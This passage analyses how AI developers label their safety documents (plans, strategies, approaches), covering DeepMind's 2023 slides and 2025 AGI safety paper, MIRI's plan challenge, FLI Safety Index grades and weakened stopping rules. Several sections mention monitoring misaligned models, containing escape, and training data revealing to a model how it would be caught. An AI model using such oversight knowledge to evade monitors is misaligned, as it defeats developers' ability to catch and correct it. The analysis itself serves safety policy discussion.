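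In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers could see that Anthropic had let the evaluators in, but they had to take METR's word for much of the reasoning, which is still better than having to take Anthropic's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called the original commitment excellent but thought it had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because the developers have intellectual property to protect.

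The essay he was reviewing, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out in November. In it, Amodei again refers to his "three-step plan" and offers an "early outline" of possible legislation built on five principles, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He uses "theory of change" and "overall strategy" for the idea he founded Anthropic on, that a careful company can induce its competitors to copy its safety practices. "Strategy" fits by Rumelt's test because Amodei names an obstacle (competition tempts companies to cut corners), a policy for dealing with it and at least one specific action, which is asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic.

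Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. In 2023 the company said it would respond to the pessimistic scenario by gathering evidence and sounding the alarm, but it didn't say outright that it would stop its own work. Amodei's statement still leaves the question of evidence open, and Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would realise in time that AI couldn't be built safely. The 2023 text had at least named interpretability as the most likely way to find out.

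## Google DeepMind's retitled "strategy" and its 2025 "approach"

In March 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah published slides from a talk at SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, under the title *DeepMind alignment team's strategy*. They later changed the title to *Some high-level thoughts on the DeepMind alignment team's strategy* and added a note calling the original "poorly chosen". They explained that some readers seemed to think the slides were everything the team had thought or wanted to say about an "alignment plan". The team had only meant to outline its thinking, "in the interest of partial communication rather than no communication".

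Krakovna and Shah kept the word "strategy" in the new title, so they were only withdrawing the suggestion that the slides were complete. According to a disclaimer in the post, the talk gives the views of the alignment team, which DeepMind has not officially endorsed, and is "not intended to be a detailed or complete plan".

Krakovna and Shah don't say which readers misunderstood, but several commenters on the post treated the slides as a plan. One was glad that the team was "making a plan and sharing it publicly". Another called it "a pretty good plan" but found parts of it vague. The team had listed "mitigating goal misgeneralization" (preventing a model from pursuing the wrong goal in new situations) as part of its work, and this commenter thought that sounded more like a statement of the problem. They then asked for public alignment plans from Anthropic, Meta and others. Zvi Mowshowitz's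 newsletter *AI #4*, published that month, also called its section on such documents "alignment plans".

These readers had good reason to use the word "plan". Outside the post's headings and added note, Krakovna and Shah call the team's work a "plan" seven times, an "approach" three times and a "strategy" once. Krakovna, posting as Vika, had also collected some of the team's earlier posts under the title *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022).

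An outline can be sketchier than the plan it describes, but Krakovna and Shah don't say whether a fuller written plan existed. In an earlier forum discussion, a DeepMind researcher, apparently Shah, wrote that people could talk about the agendas of particular members of the safety teams, but there wasn't really one "unified agenda". That fits Soares's guess that DeepMind had no single agreed plan.

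The slides do list some "general hopes" that the plan is based on. One is that the team's techniques won't have to withstand a misaligned superintelligence, because they will make a difference earlier in training, before a model becomes that dangerous. A reader asked how far these hopes were assumptions. A member of the team, speaking only for himself, replied that most were clearly true statements that should make people more hopeful, and that the one about superintelligence described how the techniques would help. But a plan in the minimal sense has to state its assumptions, and the hope about superintelligence looks like one, because if the team fails to catch deception early, its techniques will have to work on systems they weren't designed for.

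### The labels inside the 2025 paper

Two years later, Google DeepMind published a much longer account, this time of the company's own approach. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company intends to build AGI without "severe harm", meaning incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. The 30 authors include Krakovna and Shane Legg, one of the company's founders. They describe the approach as "exploratory" and expect it to change as the field does.

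The paper begins with an extended abstract, which is the easiest part to compare with the shorter documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. These counts leave out headings, captions and footnotes.

| Word | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| approach | 29 | 0 |
| strategy | 6 | 0 |
| plan | 2 | 1 |
| agenda | 1 | 0 |
| roadmap | 1 | 0 |

About half the uses of "approach" are in the phrase "our approach" or "our safety approach". The noun "plan" appears twice, once in a point about a difficulty in "almost any alignment plan" and once in a point about testing the assumptions in "an alignment plan". Neither refers to Google DeepMind's own work. The verb appears where the authors say they can "plan ahead" for the capabilities they expect soon.

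Three of the six uses of "strategy" refer to Google DeepMind's work on misuse (people deliberately using AI to cause harm) and misalignment. The word seems to mark the more concrete parts of the approach, though not consistently. The paper says the company puts its misuse "strategy" into practice through its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for testing models and protecting dangerous ones. A few paragraphs later, it says the company puts the "approach" into practice through the same framework.

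In the introduction, the authors number the steps of each strategy. For misuse, the company tests whether a model could cause severe harm, adds protections if it could, and then tries to break them. The strategy for misalignment has four steps:

1. Get good oversight of the model, partly by using the AI itself, and train the model with it.
2. Find the cases in which the model needs oversight to behave well reliably.
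3. Use monitoring and computer security to limit the damage if the model is misaligned anyway.
4. Assess how well these protections work.

"Strategy" is a fair name for this by Rumelt's test. For misuse, the paper identifies a difficulty (a human adversary will try to reach dangerous capabilities), chooses a policy (block access) and lists actions that carry it out. The steps are ordered and end with an assessment, which brings the paper closer to a plan in the full sense than OpenAI's 2022 post or Anthropic's core views. But the steps have no dates or budgets, and the misalignment list doesn't say what the company would do if the assessment went badly. For misuse, the paper does say that the company needs stronger protections if its own testers can get a model to do a harmless stand-in for real damage.

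Outside summaries often call the paper a roadmap, as does its own introduction, which calls it "a roadmap rather than a solution" because many research problems remain open. The end of the extended abstract stresses that the approach is a "research agenda", though also "a useful roadmap for our work". The company's announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), goes further and calls it a "vital roadmap". The paper says that Google DeepMind doesn't yet know how to reach its goal, though a reader who hears only "roadmap" might reasonably assume that it does.

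### What the approach assumes

Shah and colleagues consider it plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030. They therefore want their approach to be "anytime", meaning that Google DeepMind could put its protections in place quickly if it had to. This favours methods that fit into the way companies already train models. Some theoretical methods might offer stronger guarantees, but nobody knows whether they would be ready in time. Shah and colleagues still think it is worth investing in slower research, such as applying formal mathematical methods to AI.

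Google DeepMind sees no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at human level. Because people would struggle to supervise more capable systems alone, its 2025 approach uses AI to help with oversight, for example through debate between two copies of a model.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" assumes approximate continuity, meaning that AI capabilities won't jump suddenly as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. This is the most important assumption for the label "approach" because it lets Google DeepMind test its methods on today's systems and revise them. The company expects to see the next few levels of capability coming, so it prepares for those and doesn't try to design protections for arbitrarily capable AI now.

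Continuous progress could still leave little time to find and fix problems. Suppose research effort used to double every two years, but with AI doing the research it doubles every month. Capabilities could rise by the same amount with each doubling as before, so progress would still be continuous in the paper's sense, but people would have one month instead of two years to deal with the problems that arise. The paper takes this possibility seriously because AI research could speed itself up in a runaway feedback loop.

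They answer that AI may have to take on more of the safety work. This is close to OpenAI's 2022 proposal, although Shah and colleagues treat automated alignment research as a way to speed up the work, not as the main aim. If AI research sped up dramatically, the two approaches might look quite similar in practice.

Samuel Albanie, one of the authors, discussed the assumptions with Daniel Filan on AXRP soon after the paper came out. In the interview, *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (2025), Albanie introduced the paper as "a technical research agenda", but he also talked about "our plans" and "the plan". Filan called it a "planning document" that runs to 2030. When Albanie doubted that the plan was tied to that date, Filan read him a passage in which the authors consider evidence over a five-year horizon, partly because "planning over significantly longer horizons is challenging".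 Albanie withdrew the objection and added that the team would very probably "execute a replan" within that time.

If powerful AI arrives in 2030, five years after the paper's publication, the approach covers most of the period before AGI but little of the period after it.

Albanie and Filan also discussed how specific an assumption should be. The paper assumes that the current way of building AI will continue, but Albanie interprets this loosely. Replacing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, wouldn't violate the assumption, but building AI by uploading human brains would. Filan pointed out that a more specific assumption is harder to believe but justifies more of the research. A looser one also gives critics less to check and gives the team less guidance on what to work on.

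### What it leaves out

The paper divides the risks of AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. Mistakes are cases in which an AI causes harm without realising it, and the paper says ordinary safety engineering should make severe ones very unlikely. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, so changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. The paper leaves these out because each may need its own remedy, often including new norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone.

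They also leave out governance, which they describe as at least half of the picture. If Google DeepMind protects its models against misuse and another developer doesn't, an attacker can use the other developer's model.

The paper also covers AI only up to a certain level of capability. Its illustrative example is "Exceptional AGI", which at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Albanie explained that this compares the AI only with people who already have the relevant skill, so its English writing would have to compete with that of fluent, literate adults. The paper leaves novel risks from superintelligence, and the possibility that an AI's goals drift over time, to future work.

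This last exclusion is harder to justify than the one for structural risks. Google DeepMind can't reform other companies, but it could decide what to do about a superintelligence it might build. The paper itself says that AI might pass human level and then improve very quickly, so the period between Exceptional AGI and superintelligence could be short. Postponing work on superintelligence is reasonable only if the company will still have time to solve the problems it raises, or will have AI systems it can trust to help. Even if AI improves continuously with computing power and research effort, that doesn't establish either condition.

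### The case for "approach"

Krakovna and Shah's 2023 note contains a good argument for publishing something modest. If developers waited until they had a complete plan, outsiders might see nothing for years. A partial account lets people criticise the work while it can still change. Readers may mistake it for a complete plan, as some did in 2023, but a cautious title helps prevent this.

The 2025 paper's title is cautious. It refers to "an" approach, which implies that others are possible, and to "technical" safety, which excludes governance. The extended abstract also states the exclusions up front. If the same text had appeared as *Google DeepMind's plan for AGI*, readers could fairly have complained that it left out structural risks and superintelligence. Calling it an approach makes a smaller claim, and the paper largely meets it.

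A document can also be useful without being a complete plan. Albanie told Filan that the authors wanted to explain their choices and hear criticism of those choices from inside and outside the company. Writing the paper had made them examine assumptions that had only been implicit in their research, and ask when they would have to "throw some of this stuff away". Bensinger had wanted plans for much the same reason. The 2025 paper sets out its assumptions better than most documents presented as plans, and it easily counts as a plan in the minimal sense.

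The argument supports the label but not every omission, because a company that is open about having no answer to a problem may still need one.

### What others called it

Google described the paper in several ways. Google (2025) introduced it in a short notice as "our views on AGI safety and security" and a "starting point for vital conversations". Dragan and colleagues also described a "systematic and comprehensive approach". "Systematic" is fair, but "comprehensive" poorly describes a paper that sets aside two of its four risk areas.

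Reporters made the approach sound even more complete. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind outlines safety framework for future AGI development* (2025) called it a "comprehensive framework", a "strategy" and "one of the clearest commitments yet" from the company. A reader could easily confuse this "framework" with the company's Frontier Safety Framework, a separate document. The word "commitment" hardly suits the approach, since the paper calls it exploratory.

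Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, used "approach" and "risk mitigation strategy" for Fortune, while a Google spokesperson told her the DeepMind paper was a "position paper". She also wrote that the paper accused OpenAI of being "overly focused on alignment research". It actually said that OpenAI focuses on *automating* that research. The difference matters because the paper is itself largely about alignment.

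The label didn't satisfy critics worried about the substance. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, told Fortune that the team was making an "admirable effort" but that "much more is needed". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that AGI is too loosely defined for scientists to evaluate rigorously. Google's spokesperson replied that the approach could apply to more than one definition. That may be true of security and monitoring, which are useful for many kinds of system, but a loose definition makes it harder for outsiders to tell when the company has reached the situation it is preparing for.

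One commenter on an alignment forum called the paper's contents a "plan" for dealing with misuse and misalignment. The commenter thought safety at Google DeepMind depended less on better plans from the safety team than on whether the company's leaders, who control the budget and are not bound by the team's plans, would support moderately costly measures.

### Shah on planning and committing

On 4 December 2025, Rob Wiblin interviewed Shah for the 80,000 Hours podcast. The transcript has a chapter called "Google DeepMind's actual plan for building AGI safely", and Wiblin calls the 2025 paper both a position paper and a plan there. Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, said at the start that his opinions were his own, not the company's.

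When Wiblin asked Shah which of the things the company was "committing to doing" he wanted to highlight, Shah changed the phrase to "planning to do". By a commitment he means a written promise to take some action and not to change one's mind. He thinks making one is a mistake when research keeps changing what the best action is.

In his example, some researchers two or three years earlier wanted to train models on more papers and forum posts about alignment, so that the models could help with alignment research. Opinion has since moved towards removing that material, because it might teach a model to imitate a malicious AI or reveal to a misaligned model how its developers intend to catch it. A company that had promised to add the data would now have to break its promise or do something it thought was unsafe.

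Wiblin replied that promises also help people coordinate and protect against the temptation to behave badly later, and that outsiders might not trust the company to do whatever seems reasonable when the time comes. Shah thought companies would find ways out of their promises anyway, and preferred giving independent experts enough access to examine what the companies are doing. He also defended the first version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which critics had called weak because it never used the word "commit". He thought it gave the public a more accurate idea of what Google would do. This is probably the best argument for modest labels generally, because a company that promises less may be easier to believe.

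Shah also said that his team usually plans three months to five years ahead, checking whether the company is prepared for problems that might arise in that time. If it isn't, the company might slow down, pause development or talk to governments. A reader of *rohin shah on agi safety*, a LessWrong copy of the transcript, took this to mean that the team was "ready to support a pause" if it saw imminent danger. Shah had said only that the company would "possibly" pause, and in that passage he didn't say how unprepared it would have to be.

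He does not aim to solve every problem of superintelligence in advance. He said it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have identified all the problems, or even to have a plan for solving them. One of his examples comes from anthropic reasoning, the study of what observers should infer from the fact that they exist. On some theories, a person and a perfectly aligned AI should reach different beliefs from the same evidence. That might be a reason not to delegate certain research to AI, but nobody needs to settle the question today.

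Wiblin suggested that this meant planning for the next model or two and hoping the future would take care of itself. Shah disagreed. His team was already monitoring the written reasoning that models produce before they answer, and was working on a replacement for this method, which he expected to remain useful for about four years. He was willing to call this "medium-term planning".

In Bratman's terms, Shah thinks the missing steps are not yet required. Whether he is right depends on how much time is left. He guessed that AI systems might take about a decade to match human AI researchers, and that progress would then accelerate over years, not months. On that schedule, his team can replan several times. If powerful AI arrives by 2030, as the 2025 paper allows, a five-year horizon leaves much less time to work on problems that nobody has started on.

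Shah also said that his team's difficulty was now getting ideas into the company's products, not finding them. Each version of Gemini, Google DeepMind's main AI model, must meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly make something else worse. The company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time, so the order and resourcing of the work are especially important. The numbered strategies in the 2025 paper don't specify which protections the company would introduce first or how much it would spend on them.

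## What critics mean when they ask for a plan

The "medium-term planning" that Shah described counts as a plan by some critics' standards but not by others'. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wanted companies to write down what they intended to do and what they were assuming. Other critics also want measurable goals, a timetable and a budget, and some won't call anything a plan unless they think it would work.

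### The MIRI challenge

In December 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to settle on a plan, write it up, and announce it as the organisation's own, as they thought OpenAI had done. They didn't expect events to follow any such plan. Rob Bensinger explains that, in their view, writing a plan forces a company to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice conflicts between them. Suppose a company's safety team assumes it will have a year to study each new model, while its research managers expect AI to design a successor every month. Nobody may notice the contradiction until both assumptions are written down together.

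A written plan also helps when an assumption turns out to be false. The company can change the plan, then trace which of its other beliefs and policies depended on the old version. Outsiders can debate the plan too. Yudkowsky and Soares liked the idea of companies competing to have the most sensible one.

Critics allowed companies to leave gaps in a plan. It could branch wherever the company expected to learn something important later, and it could be vague about sensitive steps. Some good ideas sound strange, and a short public summary might permanently put people off them. Other steps might rest on insights into how AGI works that would help competitors build it. But even a minimal plan had to offer much more than an intention to build AGI and be especially conscientious about safety once the company had it.

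OpenAI's 2022 post passed this test. Yudkowsky's impression was that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan, not even a secret one. Bensinger admitted in a footnote that nobody had shown the companies a draft, and he hoped the impression was completely wrong.

Both companies published something the following March. A reader later listed three "statements" under the challenge: OpenAI's post, a DeepMind text from 7 March 2023 (presumably Krakovna and Shah's slides) and an Anthropic text (presumably its "core views"). Anthropic's text, which sets out three scenarios, comes closest to what Yudkowsky and Soares had asked for. The slides fall short because DeepMind had not endorsed them.

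### Replies to the challenge

The commenter who called OpenAI's proposal a "meta-plan" began by asking who at the company endorsed it. The commenter argued that AI assistants that speed up alignment research would probably speed up AI research in general, so if the proposal failed, OpenAI would have made things worse. The commenter thought nobody in charge of the whole company could responsibly adopt such a proposal, and so assumed that it came from the alignment team alone and that the team had no say over how fast its colleagues built more capable models. If so, the post described what one team would do with whatever models the rest of OpenAI produced, rather than the company's plan.

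The commenter wanted OpenAI to publish not only a list of assumptions but also predictions that could prove an assumption wrong, and to set up a system for checking those predictions and changing course. In one of the commenter's examples, OpenAI's alignment researchers would use each new model for their work while other staff were already building the next one. This is safe only if OpenAI can hold back the next model until the alignment work is finished, or if the current model can't do catastrophic harm in the meantime. The commenter couldn't tell which of these OpenAI was counting on, or what procedure would let anyone hold a model back.

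The commenter also compared the post to a mathematical proof. If a theorem depends on an assumption, a reader should be able to find the step in the proof that fails without it. Leike, Schulman and Wu wrote that robustness and interpretability research was important, but the commenter couldn't find the part of the proposal that would fail if OpenAI neglected that research.

These are requests for measures and contingencies, which go well beyond what Bensinger had asked for. The commenter still thanked OpenAI for publishing the plan. Another participant gave OpenAI credit for having a plan and making it public, but expected that it would eventually have to switch to a better one.

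When a MIRI staff member said that the institute had no organisational plan for solving alignment, readers argued about whether it needed one. One pointed out that MIRI wasn't developing AGI. Another replied that it did want to build a friendly AI, so its plan seemed relevant. The answer was that a very small group not actively building such a system could reasonably lack "a plan in the same sense". This distinction is fair because a company that builds a dangerous system puts other people at risk if its assumptions are wrong, while MIRI's researchers could abandon an idea without endangering anyone.

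A commenter in the discussion, apparently the same staff member, advised frontier developers to plan for a "pivotal act", an action that would end the period in which AI could destroy the world, and to choose whichever sufficient act requires the least from alignment. Another commenter objected that pivotal acts require very good judgement, which people racing to build more capable AI had not generally shown. Neither view was a condition of the challenge, since Yudkowsky and Soares credited OpenAI with having a plan even though it included no pivotal act.

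### The S.M.A.R.T. test

Yudkowsky also challenged readers to write their own criticisms of OpenAI's plan before MIRI published any. Søren Elverlin responded in January 2023 with *OpenAI’s Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*. He used George T. Doran's checklist for management goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and added four tests of his own.

| Test | Elverlin's objection to OpenAI's post |
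|---|---|
| Specific | Nobody has defined "value aligned" or "follow human intent" precisely enough for computer code, or even agreed on them informally |
| Measurable | There is no good way to quantify either goal |
| Achievable | An AI able to do alignment research is unlikely to be too narrow to be dangerous |
| Relevant | Reaching the goal would not end the period of acute risk |
| Time-bound | There are no dates and no criteria for moving from one phase to the next |
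| Robustness | The first two steps bring extinction closer, and only the third could undo the damage |
| Resources | OpenAI makes only scattered remarks about underinvestment |
| Risk analysis | OpenAI admits that the weakest useful model may be dangerous, then drops the subject |
| Review | OpenAI promises to be open about how well its techniques work, but outsiders can't tell whether it is on track |

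This is close to a plan in the full sense. OpenAI could have answered some of the objections with a few more pages. Elverlin noticed, for example, that the three "pillars" have to be overlapping phases, because each depends on the one before. He asked when OpenAI intended to move to the last one. A rough criterion for that move would have helped, even without a date.

Other objections concerned problems nobody could fix. In 2023 nobody could measure how well an AI system was aligned, so a company would have needed a scientific breakthrough to meet that test. Elverlin concludes that people should expect the plan to fail because most of its deficiencies are difficult or impossible to repair. The missing dates and measures alone don't support that conclusion, since the hospital's infection researchers may still learn how the virus spreads even though they can't say when.

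The tests for "achievable" and "relevant" differ from the others because they concern whether the plan is good. A hospital that intends to treat the virus with leeches still has a plan, even though the plan is terrible. Elverlin's verdict on relevance also depends on MIRI's view of what a plan should achieve. He says the goal leaves a gap because it wouldn't end the acute risk, and that closing the gap is hard partly because OpenAI rejects pivotal acts. Someone who expects safety to come from many developers gradually improving their methods would not count that against the post.

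Elverlin anticipates the reply that OpenAI called its text an approach. He answers that it can still be criticised as a plan, and that the label instead shows OpenAI "chose the wrong subject to write about". That criticism faults OpenAI's choice of subject, whereas testing the post against a list of planning criteria is supposed to reveal faults in the post itself. Elverlin's real complaint is that a company trying to build AGI owes the public a plan for surviving it. That complaint is reasonable whatever the 2022 post was called, and would be just as reasonable if OpenAI had published nothing.

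A commenter made a similar point more gently, saying that OpenAI's short posts weren't meant to contain many specifics, but that people should hold a leading AGI company to a high standard and encourage it to publish more detailed plans. The same commenter was much less sure about another of Elverlin's suspicions, that OpenAI's alignment work might be "alignment-washing", a cover similar to corporate greenwashing. The commenter said a vague plan could be a sign of bad faith, but could also come from people who are still working out the details and want to share what they have. Elverlin agreed that the accusation was very speculative.

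He also worried about what would happen if the plan failed. He imagined OpenAI's alignment team discovering that people can't evaluate research by an AI that is trying to deceive them, or that no model is both safe and useful for alignment. He doubted that the chief executive would stop work on more capable models if the team asked. Adding a contingency plan to the document wouldn't settle this doubt, because someone with enough authority would still have to carry it out.

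Elverlin conceded that nobody else had a realistic plan for solving alignment either, but said that "reality doesn't grade on a curve". He thought everyone would die if no company met the standard, no matter how the companies compared with one another.

Part of the discussion under his post was about the word "alignment". Elverlin objected that OpenAI stretched it to cover toxic and biased answers, when the goal should be that AI doesn't kill everyone. A commenter, apparently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replied that the term had never meant only that, and accused people in the field of "smuggling complicated empirical claims" into definitions. Elverlin then dropped the claim that alignment had ever referred exclusively to existential risk. The same warning applies to "plan", because someone who counts only a route to ending the acute risk as a plan has built an assumption about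 what kind of route would work into the definition.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) turned the demand for a plan into a grade. The institute's staff collected public documents, sent a questionnaire to six companies, and gave the evidence to a panel of seven experts with a rough marking guide. Each expert gave the companies letter grades for whole domains, such as risk assessment or governance, and decided how much weight each piece of evidence deserved. The institute published the averages. The latest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and again has seven reviewers. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur served on both panels, while Yoshua Bengio served on the 2024 panel but not the 2026 one.

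The institute isn't a neutral examiner, because it also campaigns against unsafe superintelligence. Since 2025 it has promoted a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the technology is controllable and has public support. One of the 2026 indicators for information sharing is whether a company has endorsed that statement. This indicator is outside the existential safety domain, where the demand for a plan appears, but it means companies can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's politics.

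The first edition called this domain "Existential Safety Strategy" and gave it four indicators: a company's strategy for control and alignment, its goals for AI capabilities, its own safety research, and its support for outside researchers. By 2026 the institute had shortened the name to "Existential Safety" and replaced the indicator on capability goals with one on how companies monitor and control the models they use internally. The other three remained in some form, so only one of the four indicators is mainly about having a strategy.

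### What the institute wants in a strategy

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), each company should publish something covering three periods:

- **Before AGI:** a credible, detailed agenda that is "highly likely to solve" the core problems of alignment and control very soon. The company should be able to show that it can detect misaligned systems and keep them from escaping, and have protocols for serious warning signs.
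- **The arrival of AGI:** a detailed plan for managing the transition, with clear criteria for halting development or deployment. The company should also have a roadmap to computer security that can withstand terrorists and well-resourced states, and it should get there before it develops critically dangerous systems.
- **After AGI:** a description of how the company would govern superintelligence or let society control it. This includes stopping insiders from using it to seize political power, and sharing the benefits if AI causes mass unemployment.

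The institute uses "agenda", "plan", "roadmap" and "strategy" for parts of the same requirement, with no apparent difference in meaning. It also looks for clear governance, resources and step-by-step implementation. It is therefore asking for at least a plan in the full sense. The phrase "highly likely to solve" makes the requirement stricter, because a company could give every step a date and a budget and still get a poor grade if the reviewers didn't believe the steps would work.

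Some of the rules resemble points from the MIRI discussion. The institute's staff record whether a company's leaders declared a document its strategy or safety researchers merely proposed it, which is what the "meta-plan" commenter wanted to know about OpenAI's post. They ignore documents that are mainly about what other people should do. Amodei's three-step plan came out after the evidence deadline of 3 June 2026, but much of it might not have counted anyway, because two of the steps depend on other companies and governments.

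Yudkowsky had guessed that there were no secret plans, but the institute can usually grade only what a company discloses, and it admits that this makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor strategy. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it had an internal strategy for existential risk but no explicit public one, and still received an F for the domain. An unpublished strategy is useless to someone who wants to criticise a company's assumptions, but staff could still follow it in an emergency, so the F is weak evidence about whether Z.ai is prepared.

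The evidence sheets for the three leading companies all begin by reporting that staff found no explicit strategy explaining how the company would "ensure" that AGI is controlled or aligned. Yet staff describe *How we think about safety and alignment* as the company's "strategy" later in OpenAI's sheet, and they summarise the 2025 approach in Google DeepMind's sheet as a research agenda that contains a strategy for misalignment. These descriptions are consistent with the opening finding if "ensure" is taken literally, because the companies have explained how they are trying to align AGI, but none of them claims to know that it will succeed.

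The sheets also have a column for a "quantitative safety plan", which would put numerical limits on the risk of losing control. Staff found no such public plan at any of the nine companies. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, quotes Russell asking for proof that a company can reduce the annual risk to one in a hundred million, the standard for nuclear reactors. Russell says companies instead admit that the risk could be one in ten, or even one in three, and can't justify those numbers.

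Russell had already said in *AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024) that current methods, which train vast opaque models on vast amounts of data, might never support such a guarantee. If he is right, no company using those methods could write a plan that satisfied him, and his request for one amounts to an argument for building AI differently or not building it yet.

### The grades

These are the grades for existential safety in the four editions so far.

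| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | D+ | D- | D | F (all three) |
| July 2025 | D or lower | D or lower | D or lower | D or lower (all four) |
| December 2025 | D | D | D | F (all five) |
| July 2026 | D+ | D+ | D | F (all six) |

The July 2025 row relies on The Guardian's *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025), which reported that no company had scored above a D. The December 2025 grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both scored above a D, with a D+ each. The sentence "No company exceeds C-; most score D or below" in the full report is literally true but misleading, because it suggests that at least one company earned a C-, and none did.

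Even a D+ is little evidence that a company has a strategy. In the marking guide, a D means a weak strategy with vague or incomplete plans, and an F means no credible strategy, a lack of safeguards or increased catastrophic risk. But the report says the three highest-graded companies had "no explicit safety strategy" and did better than the others only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. A company could therefore raise its grade without writing a plan.

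The small differences between the leaders don't mean much either. The institute lists 40 safety publications for Google DeepMind and 28 for OpenAI, yet OpenAI got the higher grade. A D and a D+ differ by 0.3 grade points, and on a panel of four, one reviewer changing a D to a C would raise the average by 0.25. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a company improved, the reviewers changed their minds, or a new reviewer was more generous.

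No company has reached a C- for existential safety in any of the four editions, even as the panels changed and the number of company documents grew. This consistency is more informative than what has changed. A C takes only a "basic strategy" with general preparedness and limited safeguards, much less than the institute's full definition requires. Reviewers clearly think the companies are doing badly, though lack of a plan isn't always the reason.

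### From "inadequate" to "none"

The index's wording has shifted repeatedly, sometimes within a day. In December 2024 the report called the companies' current strategies "inadequate". In the press release, Hardin wrote that the companies had "no adequate strategy", while Krueger said that they had "no strategy" to prevent AI from ending humanity. The first two claims are compatible, but Krueger's is different and hard to defend unless a strategy must be likely to succeed to count as one.

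*Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* (Hardin, July 2025) used the shorter domain name "Existential Safety". The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) again calls current strategies inadequate and adds that no company has "robust, reliable, plans" for protecting the public from its products. The Guardian quoted one reviewer as saying that none had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan". This complaint is more useful than most because a reader doesn't have to decide whether AI alignment is possible before checking whether the parts of a plan fit together and whether anyone could carry them out.

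Cumming's press release for the December 2025 edition says that no company had a "robust strategy" for controlling AI smarter than people. Journalists tended to drop "robust". Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025) described this as a failure of planning, and Kulp (2025), in an article carried by Fortune, wrote that many of the companies were chasing superintelligence but "lack a plan". By contrast, Denver7's *AI safety report warns industry is 'structurally unprepared' for rising risks* quoted the report's own phrase, "credible long-term risk-management strategies".

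"Credible" had become the usual adjective by 2026. The full report of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026 Edition* (2026) says that the leading companies lack "credible plans" to control the AI they are developing. On the index's web page, Krueger calls the lack of progress towards "credible AI Safety plans" scandalous. His wording is more careful than in 2024, because it allows that the companies have plans he doesn't believe in. Yudkowsky and Soares also counted OpenAI's plan as a plan, although they didn't believe in it.

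Saying that a company has no plan is a weaker criticism than saying it has no credible plan. If someone says that Google DeepMind has no plan, the company can point to 145 pages about its approach. A reviewer who has read those pages and doesn't believe them is harder to answer. One reviewer in 2026 called Anthropic's mitigation plan "sensible but entirely inadequate", and so evidently thought Anthropic had a plan.

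Several of the 2026 objections are of this kind. A reviewer argued that interpretability can't be the main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention", meaning that finding a dangerous goal inside a model doesn't remove it. Another objection was that interpretability research covers only the inside of the model, not the circumstances in which people use it. A reviewer also doubted that alignment was enough, since some of the worst harms so far, including cases of psychosis and suicide and help with cyberattacks, came from models that were too eager to please. To answer these objections, a company would need evidence or different research rather than a timetable.

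### Rules for stopping

The index is more convincing on the question of when a company would halt development. A stopping rule is the part of an AI safety document that most resembles the hospital's rule about cancelling operations after the tenth case, and anyone can compare the rule's wording across versions of the document.

The institute's staff did this for Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In the first version, the company wrote that in certain circumstances it "would put on hold further deployment or development". The second version said that its response "may involve" doing so, and versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain no such commitment. At its most serious capability threshold, Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations". OpenAI still says it would halt development of a model that reached its Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. However, it may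 adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause whenever its models became more capable than its safety procedures could handle. Under the 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would delay development only while it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what several companies do, so taking strong precautions alone could be counterproductive. That may be correct, because a less careful competitor might take the lead. But the new condition makes the rule much harder to check, because outsiders would have to know how far ahead Anthropic thinks it is, as well as how dangerous its model is.

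Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers called these changes "moving the goalposts". The changes are a serious loss for anyone who had relied on the earlier rules, and they support Shah's prediction that companies would find ways out of their promises. Russell went further on the institute's web page, saying that companies are now "planning to release" new systems even when that is demonstrably unsafe. The revised policies let companies keep going in circumstances where they had once said they would stop, but this doesn't show that they intend to release systems they know to be unsafe.

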